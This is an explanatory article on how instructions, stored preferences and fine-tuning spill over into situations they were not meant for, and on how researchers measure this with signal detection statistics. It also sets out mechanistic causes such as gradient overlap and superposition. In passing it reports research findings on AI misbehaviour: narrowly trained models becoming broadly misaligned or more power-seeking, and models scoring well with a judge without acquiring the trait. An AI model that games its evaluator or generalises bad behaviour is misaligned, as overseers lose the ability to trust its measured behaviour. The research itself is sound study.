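# Instruction and heuristic spillover in language models, and its dependence on scale

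## What spillover is and how it differs from other failures

In research on language models, spillover occurs when an instruction or training changes a model's behaviour in situations that its author or designer did not have in mind. Researchers also use the terms "overgeneralisation", "over-application" and "leakage", usually for one particular way that spillover arises.

Suppose a shop runs a language model as an assistant on its website, and the manager adds a line to the model's instructions telling it to offer a ten per cent discount to customers who complain. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The model apologises and offers her the discount, as the manager wanted. Another customer asks how to walk to the shop from the station. The model gives him correct directions but also offers him the discount, although he hasn't complained.

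An instruction's scope is the set of situations in which its author wants it to apply. The broken kettle is in scope, and the request for directions is out of scope. Adherence is how often the model applies the instruction in scope, and misapplication is how often it applies it out of scope.

Some out-of-scope cases are much harder than others. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with only code. A request for a basic queue class in Python is in scope, and a question about when the Haitian revolution began is clearly out of scope. They call a prompt "near-scope" if it is like the question of whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. That question is close to the instruction's topic, but a bare code snippet would be a useless answer. The shop's near-scope case might be a customer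 who asks where to find the complaints desk.

### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. It writes an answer by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model usually has billions of parameters, and their number is its scale. Scale is different from capability, which is how well the model performs tasks, since a recent small model may do better than an older large one.

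The shop can change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by adding text to its input. A system prompt is text of this kind that comes before the conversation and that the customer normally does not see. Any text added to change behaviour is a steering prompt, even if it contains no instruction. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get short answers by putting a few questions with one-word answers into the prompt for the model to imitate. The manager could similarly paste in three old conversations in which a complaint ended with a discount. But examples don't state their scope. If all three complaints were about kettles, the examples would fit "discounts for complaints", "discounts for kettles" and "discounts for everybody".

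Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, so its effects remain when the prompt is empty. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so nobody has to write the right answer beforehand. Either method, or a prompt, can give the model a heuristic, which is a simple rule of behaviour that is right in some situations and wrong in others.

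A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can read hidden states, and can also overwrite them during a run to see whether the answer changes. Hidden states matter to this subject because they may contain information that never appears in the answer.

### Four routes

The most obvious source of spillover is an explicit instruction, and spillover can occur even when the instruction states its scope. Stephan and colleagues studied requests such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that models with such a request in the prompt also applied it where it was irrelevant.

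Oesterheld and colleagues also worried about spillover, in their case from a "surrogate goal". They wanted an agent that bargains on a user's behalf to treat a threat to burn money exactly as it would treat a threat to harm the user, so that a blackmailer has something harmless to threaten. This goal should affect the agent only when somebody makes a threat. An agent that applied it more broadly might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To look for such effects, they wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money could burn but nobody was threatening anyone.

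Stored preferences are a second route to spillover. Many assistants now keep notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat and then asks for a letter to a court clerk requesting a filing extension. The jokes should stay out of the letter. In the shop, the model might have a note that a customer likes to hear about offers, saved while she was buying shoes. When she later asks where she can hand in a lost wallet, the model begins its answer with an offer on sandals. Technically, a stored preference differs little from an instruction, since both reach the model as text in its input. But the user expressed the preference on another occasion, often in passing, and probably didn't think about when it should stop applying.

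Irrelevant content in a prompt can influence the answer even when it isn't an instruction. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a" and got "school bus driver". They named this effect semantic leakage, meaning that the answer is more closely related in meaning to a word in the prompt than one would expect in ordinary text. To test whether the model is only using what it knows about the man, *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses prompts in which Henry likes koalas and the question is about Michael's favourite food. The mention of koalas still influenced the answers. Even without a discount rule, the shop's model could make a similar mistake if a customer wrote that she was standing outside the railway's complaints office and needed directions, and the reply began with an apology. The word "complaints"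 has almost no scope in that message, because she meant it to affect only the route.

The remaining route is a trained habit. If the shop fine-tunes its model on a thousand conversations in which staff gave discounts to unhappy customers, the model may start offering discounts generally, or it may become more yielding in other ways and agree to refunds that the shop does not give. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) study the second possibility in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They use a system prompt, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to push a model towards one trait, then measure the other traits in a set of 24. They define spillover as the change in a trait they did not target, so it runs from one trait to another. Offering discounts generally is spillover from one situation to another, and this difference matters when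 comparing results. They find, for example, that a model trained to claim that it is sentient often becomes more power-seeking.

### Neighbouring failures

If the customer with the broken kettle gets an apology and no discount, the model has failed to follow its instruction. Here the instruction changes behaviour too little, whereas in spillover it changes behaviour in too many places. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) isolates this failure in small models by giving each model the same input under two instructions, one to do the task normally and one to pursue a clearly defined alternative. A model that still gives the ordinary correct answer under the alternative instruction has ignored it and fallen back on its usual behaviour. The experiment measures adherence because it varies the instruction and holds the training fixed, though the result could also accurately be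 described as a trained habit spilling into a situation where the prompt rules it out.

A model that ignores every instruction never misapplies one, so a low misapplication rate means little on its own. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the model that misapplied preferences least often also applied appropriate preferences least often.

Obeying the wrong party is also different from spillover. Suppose the system prompt forbids discounts, a customer demands one, and the model gives in. Both instructions apply, and the model has ranked them wrongly. OpenAI's published specification for its models, quoted in *Control Illusion* (2025), gives the developer's message precedence over the user's in such conflicts. Models do not reliably follow that order. In one test in *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt allows only English and the user allows only French, and the model starts with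 a long passage in French before drifting into English. The case of the man at the station involves no such conflict. He did not ask for a discount, nobody told the model to refuse him one, and the instruction did not apply to his conversation.

Wanted generalisation is harder to separate from spillover, because the same ability produces both. A customer who writes "third kettle this year, and it leaks" has not used the word "complain", but the manager would still expect the model to recognise a complaint. An instruction that applied only to the exact cases its author had listed would be close to useless. Researchers therefore have to say which kinds of carrying-over they do not count as spillover. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies cross-domain leakage, in which a stored fact from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another. It counts this as a failure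 only if the fact is irrelevant to answering well. It also includes 100 test cases in which the model ought to use its stored facts, so that a model cannot do well on every test by ignoring its memory. Hunter and colleagues similarly accept that some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are intrinsically related, so a change in one should be expected to change the other.

### Where the line depends on the author

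Suppose a third customer writes to the shop, "I have been round the block twice because your map is wrong. Where is the entrance?" He is asking for directions, but he is also complaining. If the manager wrote the instruction to placate anyone the shop has annoyed, he is in scope and should get the ten per cent. If she wrote it to settle complaints about faulty goods, he is out of scope, and offering it to him is a misapplication. Nothing in the conversation or the instruction's wording shows which she meant. We would have to ask her, and she may never have considered a complaint like this.

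Real preferences raise the same difficulty. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of whether a lasting preference still applies when the context changes, gives the example of a user who likes challenging routes and is planning a family outing with children. Most people would ignore that preference when planning the outing. But a parent whose teenagers climb every weekend might be disappointed by a gentle path, and the assistant can't tell this from the stored sentence alone. Gonen and colleagues make a similar point about semantic leakage, writing that its effects depend on the user and the application and are not necessarily good or bad.

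Test designers mostly deal with this by removing the doubtful cases. Yoon and colleagues had three annotators judge independently whether each preference suited each recipient and task, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. That removed 5.7% of the candidate preferences. They had also dropped whole settings, such as a negotiation with an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, where the right tone depends on how one sees the relationship. This seems right for a diagnostic test, since errors on clear cases are easy to identify. But the resulting rates describe situations in which the scope is obvious to a human reader, and "obvious" here rests on the judgment of three of the paper's own authors. Such a test doesn't measure how often assistants overstep in the less clear situations of ordinary use.

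### Two hypotheses

Two explanations of the shop assistant's mistake lead to different expectations about larger models.

The capacity hypothesis holds that a small model cannot represent the scope because it has too little capacity, meaning how much it can represent and compute. Such a model might have one coarse notion of "customer with a problem" that covers both the broken kettle and the man at the station, so it could not tell them apart. Parameter count stands in for capacity, which nobody observes directly, so the hypothesis predicts that spillover shrinks with scale. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, an openly speculative LessWrong forum post, makes a similar claim informally about models that learn bad behaviour in one narrow area and then show it widely. Its author suspects that large enough models develop finer-grained internal features for different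 kinds of bad behaviour, but adds that behaviour that depends on detecting the narrow area remains unreliable.

The rival hypothesis is that the model can tell where the instruction applies but tends to apply it elsewhere too. Discrimination is how well a model separates in-scope from out-of-scope situations, regardless of its response bias, which is its overall readiness to apply the instruction. Suppose one model offers the discount to 60 of 100 complainers and 55 of 100 people asking for directions, while another offers it to 98 and 55. Both misapply the instruction equally often, but the first barely distinguishes the two groups, while the second distinguishes them quite well and is far too ready to offer the discount. More parameters might help the first model but need not help the second, whose problem is a response bias that training may have produced and that more training of the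 same kind could strengthen.

Behaviour alone cannot fully settle whether a model has registered the difference between the two customers, because it could do so in its hidden states and still give both the same reply. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They copied hidden states from one run into another, reversing the rule in some prompts so that they could distinguish the effect of copying the truth of the condition from that of copying the answer word. States from a band of middle layers carried over whether the condition held, while states from later layers carried over the answer word. So, at least for toy rules, even fairly small models can represent whether a condition holds separately from the answer they give. However, these models got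 nearly all the answers right, and the experiment does not show what the hidden states look like when a model misapplies a rule.

Yoon and colleagues lean towards the second hypothesis. All ten of their models could list every stored preference when asked, and they conclude that models treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere. The recall test rules out forgetting, but a model could still remember the emoji preference and fail to predict that a court clerk would object to emojis.

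Both hypotheses could be true of the same model, and how much each explains may differ between routes. The capacity hypothesis looks weakest for irrelevant content, where larger models leaked more in a scaling analysis by Smilga (2025), cited in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026).

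## How spillover is measured

The capacity hypothesis and its rival predict different behavior both in scope and out of scope, so a test needs cases of both kinds. In the shop example, model A offered the discount to 60 of 100 complainers and 55 of 100 people asking for directions, while model B offered it to 98 and 55, respectively. Model B's 200 answers fill a two-by-two table.

| | Offered the discount | Did not offer it |
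|---|---|---|
| In scope (complaint) | 98 (hits) | 2 (misses) |
| Out of scope (directions) | 55 (false alarms) | 45 (correct rejections) |

Adherence is the hits divided by the top row's total, 98/(98 + 2), or 98%. Misapplication is the false alarms divided by the bottom row's total, 55/(55 + 45), or 55%. Each rate uses only its own row, so it doesn't depend on how many cases of the other kind the tester wrote.

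Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, depends on how many of a benchmark's cases call for leaving a preference out. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) count 1,950 cases in the BenchPreS benchmark, and in 1,287 of them the model should leave the preference out. A model that never applied any preference would be right 66% of the time on BenchPreS and 80% of the time on RPEval, another benchmark they use.

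The misapplication rate alone can also mislead. Suppose model C ignores the manager's instruction and offers a discount to 3 customers in every 100, whether they complain or not. Its misapplication rate of 3% looks far better than model B's 55%. Yoon and colleagues therefore also report adherence minus misapplication, which is zero for model C. This is a clear improvement, but the difference still combines how well a model separates customers who complain from those who don't with how readily it applies the instruction.

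### Discrimination and response bias

A person listening for a faint tone in noise will catch more tones if her hearing is good, but also if she answers "yes" at the slightest suspicion. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), it suits any area of psychology where people must tell two types of stimuli apart. A model that has to apply an instruction in some situations and not in others has a similar task.

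In this theory, each message produces a number inside the model, which is higher the more the message resembles a complaint. The model offers the discount whenever the number exceeds a cut-off, k. Suppose the numbers for requests for directions (out of scope) follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the numbers for complaints (in scope) follow the same curve shifted to a higher average, d′ ("d prime"). Misapplication is then the area under the directions curve to the right of k, and adherence is the area under the complaints curve to the right of k.

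Write z(x) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a share x of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.98) = 2.054. Then z(misapplication) = −k and z(adherence) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

d′ = z(adherence) − z(misapplication)

This is the measure of discrimination. Response bias is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages, which researchers call the criterion, c:

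c = k − d′/2 = −½ [z(adherence) + z(misapplication)]

A negative c means the model is biased towards applying the instruction. For model B, z(0.98) is 2.054 and z(0.55) is 0.126, so d′ = 1.93 and c = −1.09.

| Model | Adherence | Misapplication | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| B | 98% | 55% | 43 points | 1.93 | −1.09 |
| C | 3% | 3% | 0 points | 0 | 1.88 |

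(Some teaching pages, such as Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, take z from the upper end of the curve and so subtract the other way round. The value of d′ comes out the same.)

Suppose somebody could move each model's cut-off to the midpoint, where c is 0, without changing anything else. Model B would offer the discount to about 83 complainers and 17 people asking for directions. The manager would probably accept that, although 15 complainers would lose a discount they should get. Model A would offer it to about 53 and 47, so moving its cut-off would hardly be worthwhile. Model B's difference between adherence and misapplication would also rise from 43 points to 66 with no change in its discrimination, which is the practical objection to ranking models by that difference.

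The formulas require the two curves to have the same spread, which isn't guaranteed. Complaints might vary more than requests for directions, for example. Suppose the in-scope curve has an average of 2 and a spread of 2. With the cut-off at 0, adherence is 84% and misapplication is 50%, which gives d′ = 1. With the cut-off at 2, they are 50% and 2%, which gives d′ = 2. The model has the same information about its customers in both cases, but a researcher who had only reworded the instruction more cautiously would wrongly conclude that the new wording doubled discrimination.

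Jang and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring a score directly. They ask a model to write "Apply" or "Suppress" for each stored preference, and the score is the log-probability of "Apply" minus that of "Suppress". They measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen in-scope preference scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They measure bias as the average shift in scores between two versions of the prompt, weighting in-scope and out-of-scope preferences equally. This method requires access to the model's output probabilities, and it measures an explicit decision, which may differ from what the model does when it writes an answer.

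A finding that discrimination did not change also depends on how well the test can detect a change. Jang and colleagues allow for noise with a margin, which they set in advance using a fifth of the data. For an 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset, the margin was 0.122, about a quarter of the distance between chance and perfect discrimination, so a measured fall of 0.068 counted as no change. The conclusion is firmer for nine of their twelve combinations of model and dataset, where the margin was about 0.06 or less.

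They suggest a simpler check for anyone who has only the two rates. A rise in both adherence and misapplication points to a change in bias, whereas a rise in misapplication with a fall in adherence points to lost discrimination. This check can fail because discrimination can fall even when both rates rise. For example, if adherence went from 80% to 85% and misapplication from 10% to 30%, d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.56. Computing d′, even with its doubtful assumption, is better than going by the direction of the rates alone.

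### Before-and-after comparisons

The two-by-two table counts every out-of-scope discount as a misapplication, even if the instruction didn't cause it. A model that was never given the manager's line might still offer a discount to a customer who asks whether students pay less. A before-and-after design tests the same out-of-scope situation with and without the steering and measures the change.

This design also works where no answer is clearly right. In some of Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios about burning money, putting the fire out is reasonable anyway because the fire could do other damage. They therefore measured whether the surrogate goal changed the model's behaviour, without having to decide whether each action was correct.

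Any added text or training can change a model somewhat, whatever its content, so a careful study includes a neutral version as a control. To test whether a model decides differently about a preference when it must also write an answer, Jang and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only for the decision with one that asked for the decision and then an answer. A third prompt asked for the decision followed by the fixed sentence "Task completed.", which showed how much of any change came from simply having a second step. Hunter and colleagues similarly fine-tuned models on data designed to bring out no particular trait.

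The next choice is how to combine the changes from many situations. Averaging the signed changes works if only one direction is bad. Oesterheld and colleagues did this for pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, because giving in to these is always a mistake. If either direction may be wrong, increases in some situations would cancel decreases in others, and the average could hide large changes in the model's behavior. Oesterheld and colleagues squared the changes to prevent this.

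### Correcting a squared difference

Squaring also creates an estimation problem, because models choose their words partly at random and a researcher has to estimate probabilities from repeated answers. Let p be the probability that the model offers a discount in an out-of-scope situation without the steering, and q the probability with it. We want (p − q)², but we only have a and b, the shares of answers that offer a discount in a set of n answers without the steering and a set of n answers with it.

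The obvious estimate is (a − b)², and on average it is too large. For any random quantity, the average of its square equals the square of its average plus its variance (a measure of how much it scatters). The average of a − b is p − q. A single yes-or-no answer has variance p(1 − p), a share of n such answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two independent shares add up even when we subtract one share from the other. So

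average of (a − b)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n

With n = 20, the number of answers Oesterheld and colleagues collected for each threat scenario, and p = q = 0.5, the true shift is zero, but the naive estimate averages 0.0125 + 0.0125 = 0.025. The square root of that is 0.158, an apparent shift of about 16 percentage points.

Adding more scenarios would not help, because the error is upward in every scenario. The error also differs between models. If p and q were both 0.05, the false shift would be only about 7 points, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer would seem less affected by steering than one whose answers vary more, even if steering affected neither.

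The remedy is to estimate the two extra terms and subtract them. Putting a(1 − a)/n in place of p(1 − p)/n is almost right but slightly too small, since the answers in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true probability. Dividing by n − 1 makes up for this exactly:

(a − b)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1) − b(1 − b)/(n − 1)

If the model offers a discount in 10 of 20 answers before steering and 14 of 20 after it, the estimate is 0.040 − 0.013 − 0.011 = 0.016. If it offers one in 10 of 20 both times, the estimate is −0.026. A squared difference cannot be negative, but its estimate sometimes has to be. When the true difference is zero, some samples give positive estimates by chance, so others must give negative ones for the average to be zero. Rounding the negative values up to zero in each scenario would bring back the upward error. The negative averages that Oesterheld and colleagues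 report for some of their methods therefore mean that any real change was too small to detect, not that the calculation was wrong.

The square root of the mean squared change is used to make the results easier to read, so a true mean of 0.001 corresponds to about 3 percentage points. This is a rough guide, because squaring gives large changes extra weight. A mean of 0.01 could come from a 10-point shift in every scenario, or from a complete reversal in one scenario out of a hundred and no change in the rest. For an assistant that handles money, the complete reversal would surely be the greater worry. The different methods also share the same "before" answers, so an unlucky baseline sample would make all of them look worse at once.

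### Off-target and on-target change

Strong steering tends to produce larger changes in both the target behavior and other behaviors. Suppose a prompt meant to make the shop model readier to give discounts raises that readiness by 2 units on some scale, and also raises its readiness to agree to refunds by 0.5. A gentler prompt raises them by 0.4 and 0.2. The gentler prompt causes less spillover in total but more for each unit of intended change, as measured by the ratio of off-target to on-target change, which is 0.5 for the gentle prompt and 0.25 for the strong one.

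For each run, Hunter and colleagues divide the average size of the change in the untargeted traits by the change in the targeted trait, and they find a median ratio of 0.27. They left out runs that barely changed the targeted trait, because the ratio becomes enormous or meaningless when that change is close to zero. The median therefore describes only steering that worked.

The ratio uses the average size of a change, regardless of sign, and random noise inflates this average much as it inflates the naive squared difference. Hunter and colleagues limit this by using at least 100 test questions per trait, but they ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. The on-target change may also be too large in their reinforcement learning runs, because the same model judge scored both the training and the test. A model can learn to score well with a particular judge without acquiring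 much of the trait, which would make the ratio too small.

### Errors in the scope labels

Every rate calculated from the two-by-two table depends on the testers having sorted the situations correctly. If 5 in every 100 cases they label out of scope really belong in scope, a model that handles every case perfectly will have a measured misapplication rate of 5%. An error of that size hardly matters when models misapply an instruction half the time, but it matters a great deal when testing a remedy that is supposed to bring misapplication down to a few per cent.

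Yoon and colleagues used human annotators because language models gave inconsistent labels for cases that depended on context. But human annotators also have to reduce a matter of degree to two labels. RPEval has three labels, for preferences that must shape the answer, would enrich it, or are irrelevant. Jang and colleagues merged the first two into "Apply". A model that leaves out an optional preference is then scored as having failed to apply it, so its adherence is scored lower than many users would judge it to be.

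The number of labelled cases can also overstate the evidence. The 1,950 cases in BenchPreS come from 10 invented users with 5 preferences each, placed in 39 settings. If models find one user's nickname unusually hard to leave out, that affects 39 cases. Jang and colleagues partly allow for this by keeping all the preferences in one request together when they estimate uncertainty, but the same user still appears in many requests.

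### Model judges

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so most studies use another language model to decide whether an answer shows the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues give their judge one preference and one answer, and it classifies whether the answer follows the preference, without considering whether it should. On 300 answers, the judge agreed with a human annotator 88.67% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.773 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

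If the judge's errors are random, an error rate of about 11% can make a model look much worse at discrimination than it is. Suppose a model's true adherence is 90% and its true misapplication 10%, and the judge mislabels 11% of the answers that show the behaviour and 11% of those that don't. The measured rates would be about 81% and 19%, and d′ would fall from 2.56 to about 1.77. A judge that finds the behaviour too readily would instead raise both rates, which would look like response bias. The agreement figure alone doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes, so a study that tries to separate discrimination from bias should report the judge's false positives and false negatives separately.

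Checking one model judge against another is weaker than checking it against people. In Yoon and colleagues' sample, two model judges agreed with each other 92.67% of the time, more often than either agreed with the human. The judges may have been right and the human wrong, or they may have made the same mistakes. Hunter and colleagues rescored 1,200 answers with a second model and found a rank correlation of 0.92 overall, but as low as 0.69 for one trait. They checked agreement with people only by looking at examples.

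Scores from different judges may also measure different things under similar names. Jang and colleagues' "Preference Leakage Rate" is a score from 1 to 10 for how much an answer reflects a group of unwanted preferences, not the percentage of cases in which the model misapplied them.

### Overlapping tests, lost answers and the ends of the scale

In studies of spillover between traits, a test for one trait may accidentally measure another. For example, a question about whether to help a rude colleague could measure both agreeableness and cooperation, so training in cooperation would seem to spill over into agreeableness. Hunter and colleagues checked for such overlap by scoring every reference answer they had written for one trait on all the other traits. They removed or rewrote questions whose high and low answers also differed strongly on more than one unintended trait. Their training examples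 were harder to clean up, because an ordinary reply nearly always shows several traits. Some of the measured spillover may therefore come from the content of the training examples rather than from generalisation by the model.

Refusals and unusable answers can also bias the results. Oesterheld and colleagues asked again when a model refused to answer, and dropped a scenario if they still could not collect 20 answers. For GPT-3.5 with one of their methods, this left only 55 of 101 scenarios, and they greyed out those results. The scenarios a model refuses are unlikely to be a random selection, so the remaining ones may give too favourable a picture.

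Finally, a behaviour that is already almost universal can barely increase, and one that almost never occurs can barely decrease. If the shop's model gave everybody a discount before the manager wrote her line, the line could not cause any measurable spillover. Hunter and colleagues reduce this problem by converting the judge's marks to a scale that stretches the ends. On that scale, a rise from 90 to 100 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. This makes small differences near the limit visible, but it also makes the result depend heavily on whether the judge awards 97 or 100.

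d′ also becomes more sensitive to single cases as the hit rate nears 100%. With 100 cases, one more hit raises d′ about ten times as much at 98% as at 50%, and at 100% the formula gives infinity. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). A perfect adherence score then gives a z of 2.58 if the test had 100 in-scope cases and 1.98 if it had 20, so two models with perfect scores can receive different values of d′ because one was tested on fewer cases.

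## Why a model might apply a rule too widely

The measures above can show that the shop's model offers discounts to people who only want directions, but not why. There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one could be true of the same model. They lead to different predictions about whether a larger model would make the same mistake.

### Shared parameters

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so training on one situation can change the answer in another. Call the broken kettle A and the request for directions B. For each message there is a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the log-probability of a discount offer rises as that parameter increases. A training step on A adds η times A's gradient to the parameters, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To a first approximation:

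change on A = η (g_A · g_A) = η |g_A|²

change on B = η (g_B · g_A) = η |g_A| |g_B| cos φ

Here φ is the angle between the two gradients. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, build their whole analysis of how new training alters old behaviour on this expression. Dividing the change on B by the change on A gives the share that spills over:

share = cos φ × |g_B| / |g_A|

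If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is 0.3, the offer's log-probability changes 30% as much on B as on A. A step that raises it by 1 on A makes the offer about 2.7 times as likely on A and 1.35 times as likely on B. If B's gradient is twice as long as A's, the 30% becomes 60%. If the cosine is negative, the same step makes the offer less likely on B.

The cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of about 1/√d. To see why, take one direction as the first axis, so that the cosine is the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. Typical accidental overlap is therefore 0.1 at d = 100, 0.01 at d = 10,000 and about 0.00003 at a billion, so it nearly disappears in a large model.

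However, the kettle message and the request for directions are not a random pair, because both come from customers of the same shop. Ren and colleagues show that the overlap in a model's final layer is the product of two similarities. The first is between the two examples' effects on the output tokens, which is high here because the words of the discount offer are the same. The second is between the hidden states for the two messages, and Ren and colleagues note that such similarities are typically positive. Extra parameters reduce this kind of overlap only if the model uses them to make its representations of the two messages less similar.

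Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose 10,000 equally large training steps each overlap with B by 0.01. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and B moves about as far as one step moves its own example. If all the signs agree, B moves 100 times as far. Ren and colleagues use "erosion" to mean the slow loss of an old behaviour through many weak conflicts. They reduced it by giving the new training data a different answer format.

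The formula describes one training step, and fine-tuning takes many. It remains useful if the similarity between two inputs changes little during training, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports for a network that recognises handwritten digits. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from language models that behave badly in general after narrow training on bad answers. Measurements of a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This fits the shared-parameter account, since the similarities existed before the habit was trained. If such measurements failed to predict where a habit appears, that would be strong evidence against the account.

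### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, go further and prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning must change behaviour elsewhere. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other population of inputs. Leaving out constants and a scaling factor, their result is

spillover ≥ (γ r / σ)²

In this formula, r is the distance between the model's current outputs on the fine-tuning examples and the outputs the trainer wants. σ is the most that the model's outputs on those examples can change per unit of parameter movement. γ, the "tangent-space overlap", is the least that its outputs on the other population change when the parameters move one unit in any direction the fine-tuning examples can push them.

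The basic idea of the proof is that closing a gap of r requires the parameters to move by at least r/σ, and each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least γ. With r = 1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the parameters move by at least 0.5 and the other outputs change by at least 0.25. Most of the paper shows that this reasoning also holds in non-linear models, where the directions change during training.

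This is why keeping the parameters close to their starting point doesn't prevent spillover. The theorem assumes a small movement, and the direction of that movement causes the spillover. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a small network with one attention layer. They trained it on two populations of inputs, A and B, then changed the labels of 100 examples from A and trained it again with a penalty on parameter movement. The penalty substantially reduced the movement, but the outputs on B still changed a lot when A and B shared many directions.

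They also tried to rule out the idea that spillover depends on distance between inputs. Keeping the average the same, they increased the variance of B's inputs to 80 times A's, and spillover increased. This counts against a simple explanation based on distance, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because in a linear model any change in the parameters has a larger effect on larger inputs.

They write that the spillover is unavoidable "regardless of the user intent or the capacity of the model". This doesn't rule out the capacity hypothesis, because γ and σ can depend on the model's size. In their linear regression example, the bound falls as 1/d if the inputs of both populations spread evenly over d directions. If both populations lie in the same k directions, the bound stays at 1/k however many other parameters the model has. The theorem is therefore consistent with the simpler calculation,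 in which increasing the model's size removes accidental overlap but not overlap due to shared structure.

The result covers only squared error, few training examples and small parameter movements. It weakens as the number of examples grows, because the direction that matters least elsewhere sets γ. The experiments used small networks, and Awasthi and colleagues say that real language models need more detailed study.

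### Superposition

Superposition could make the capacity hypothesis true. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is a complaint", which a network represents as a direction in its hidden state. A hidden state of m numbers can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that store more than m features by letting the directions overlap.

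In one case, a network with two dimensions stores five features as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If "complaint" and "asks for directions" are neighbours, a plain request for directions registers as 0.31 of a complaint. The network can remove this false reading by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, but this also lowers the reading for a real complaint from 1 to 0.69. If a message contains both of the complaint's neighbours, the reading is 0.62, and subtracting 0.31 still leaves a false reading of 0.31. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once.

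In signal detection terms, this interference adds noise to the number that the model compares with its cut-off, which reduces discrimination. The interference should decrease as models get wider. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) explain that when far more than m directions share m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√m. They also measured the average squared overlap in four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that it falls roughly as 1/m.

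Overlaps shrink slowly as models grow. Liu and colleagues estimate that in one well-known model family, the parameter count grows as about the 2.5th power of the width. A model with ten times the parameters would then be about 2.5 times as wide, and its typical overlaps would be only 37% smaller. They also say that above 70 billion parameters, developers seem to have added layers more than width, which would not reduce the overlaps.

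Rare features are also at a disadvantage. In the toy model, only about m²/2 features can keep their overlaps small, and these tend to be the most frequent ones. The rest can have large overlaps that don't shrink with width. A feature like "complaint about the shop's map as opposed to its goods" may be rare, even though "complaint" is surely common. Near-scope cases depend on fine distinctions like this one, so they might be the last to improve. This is an extrapolation, because the measurements on real models covered the vectors for single output tokens, and nobody knows whether the features that mark an instruction's scope follow the same pattern.

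A model has to compute with a distinction as well as store it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. A model could in principle have room to store both "complaint" and "instruction about complaints" but not enough to combine them properly.

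An informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggests a way to test this account. They study connections between features that exist only because the features overlap, and describe these connections as essentially noise that doesn't help the network predict. When they trained two toy networks from different random starting points, only the useful connections matched. They ask readers to have low confidence in the note, but if the same holds in language models, spillover from superposition should differ between two training runs on the same data. If a model confuses complaints with directions in every run, superposition is probably not the cause.

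### Simplicity

"Offer a discount" is a simpler rule than "offer a discount if the customer is complaining". If every one of the thousand conversations in the shop's training data contains a complaint, both rules fit the data equally well.

Here, "simpler" could mean a shorter change to the parameters. Suppose the gradients for A and B both have length 1 and the cosine between them is c. The shortest parameter change that raises A by one unit has length 1 and also raises B by c. The shortest change that raises A by one unit without changing B has length 1/√(1 − c²).

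| Cosine between A and B | Length of the wide change | Length of the narrow change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 7.09 |

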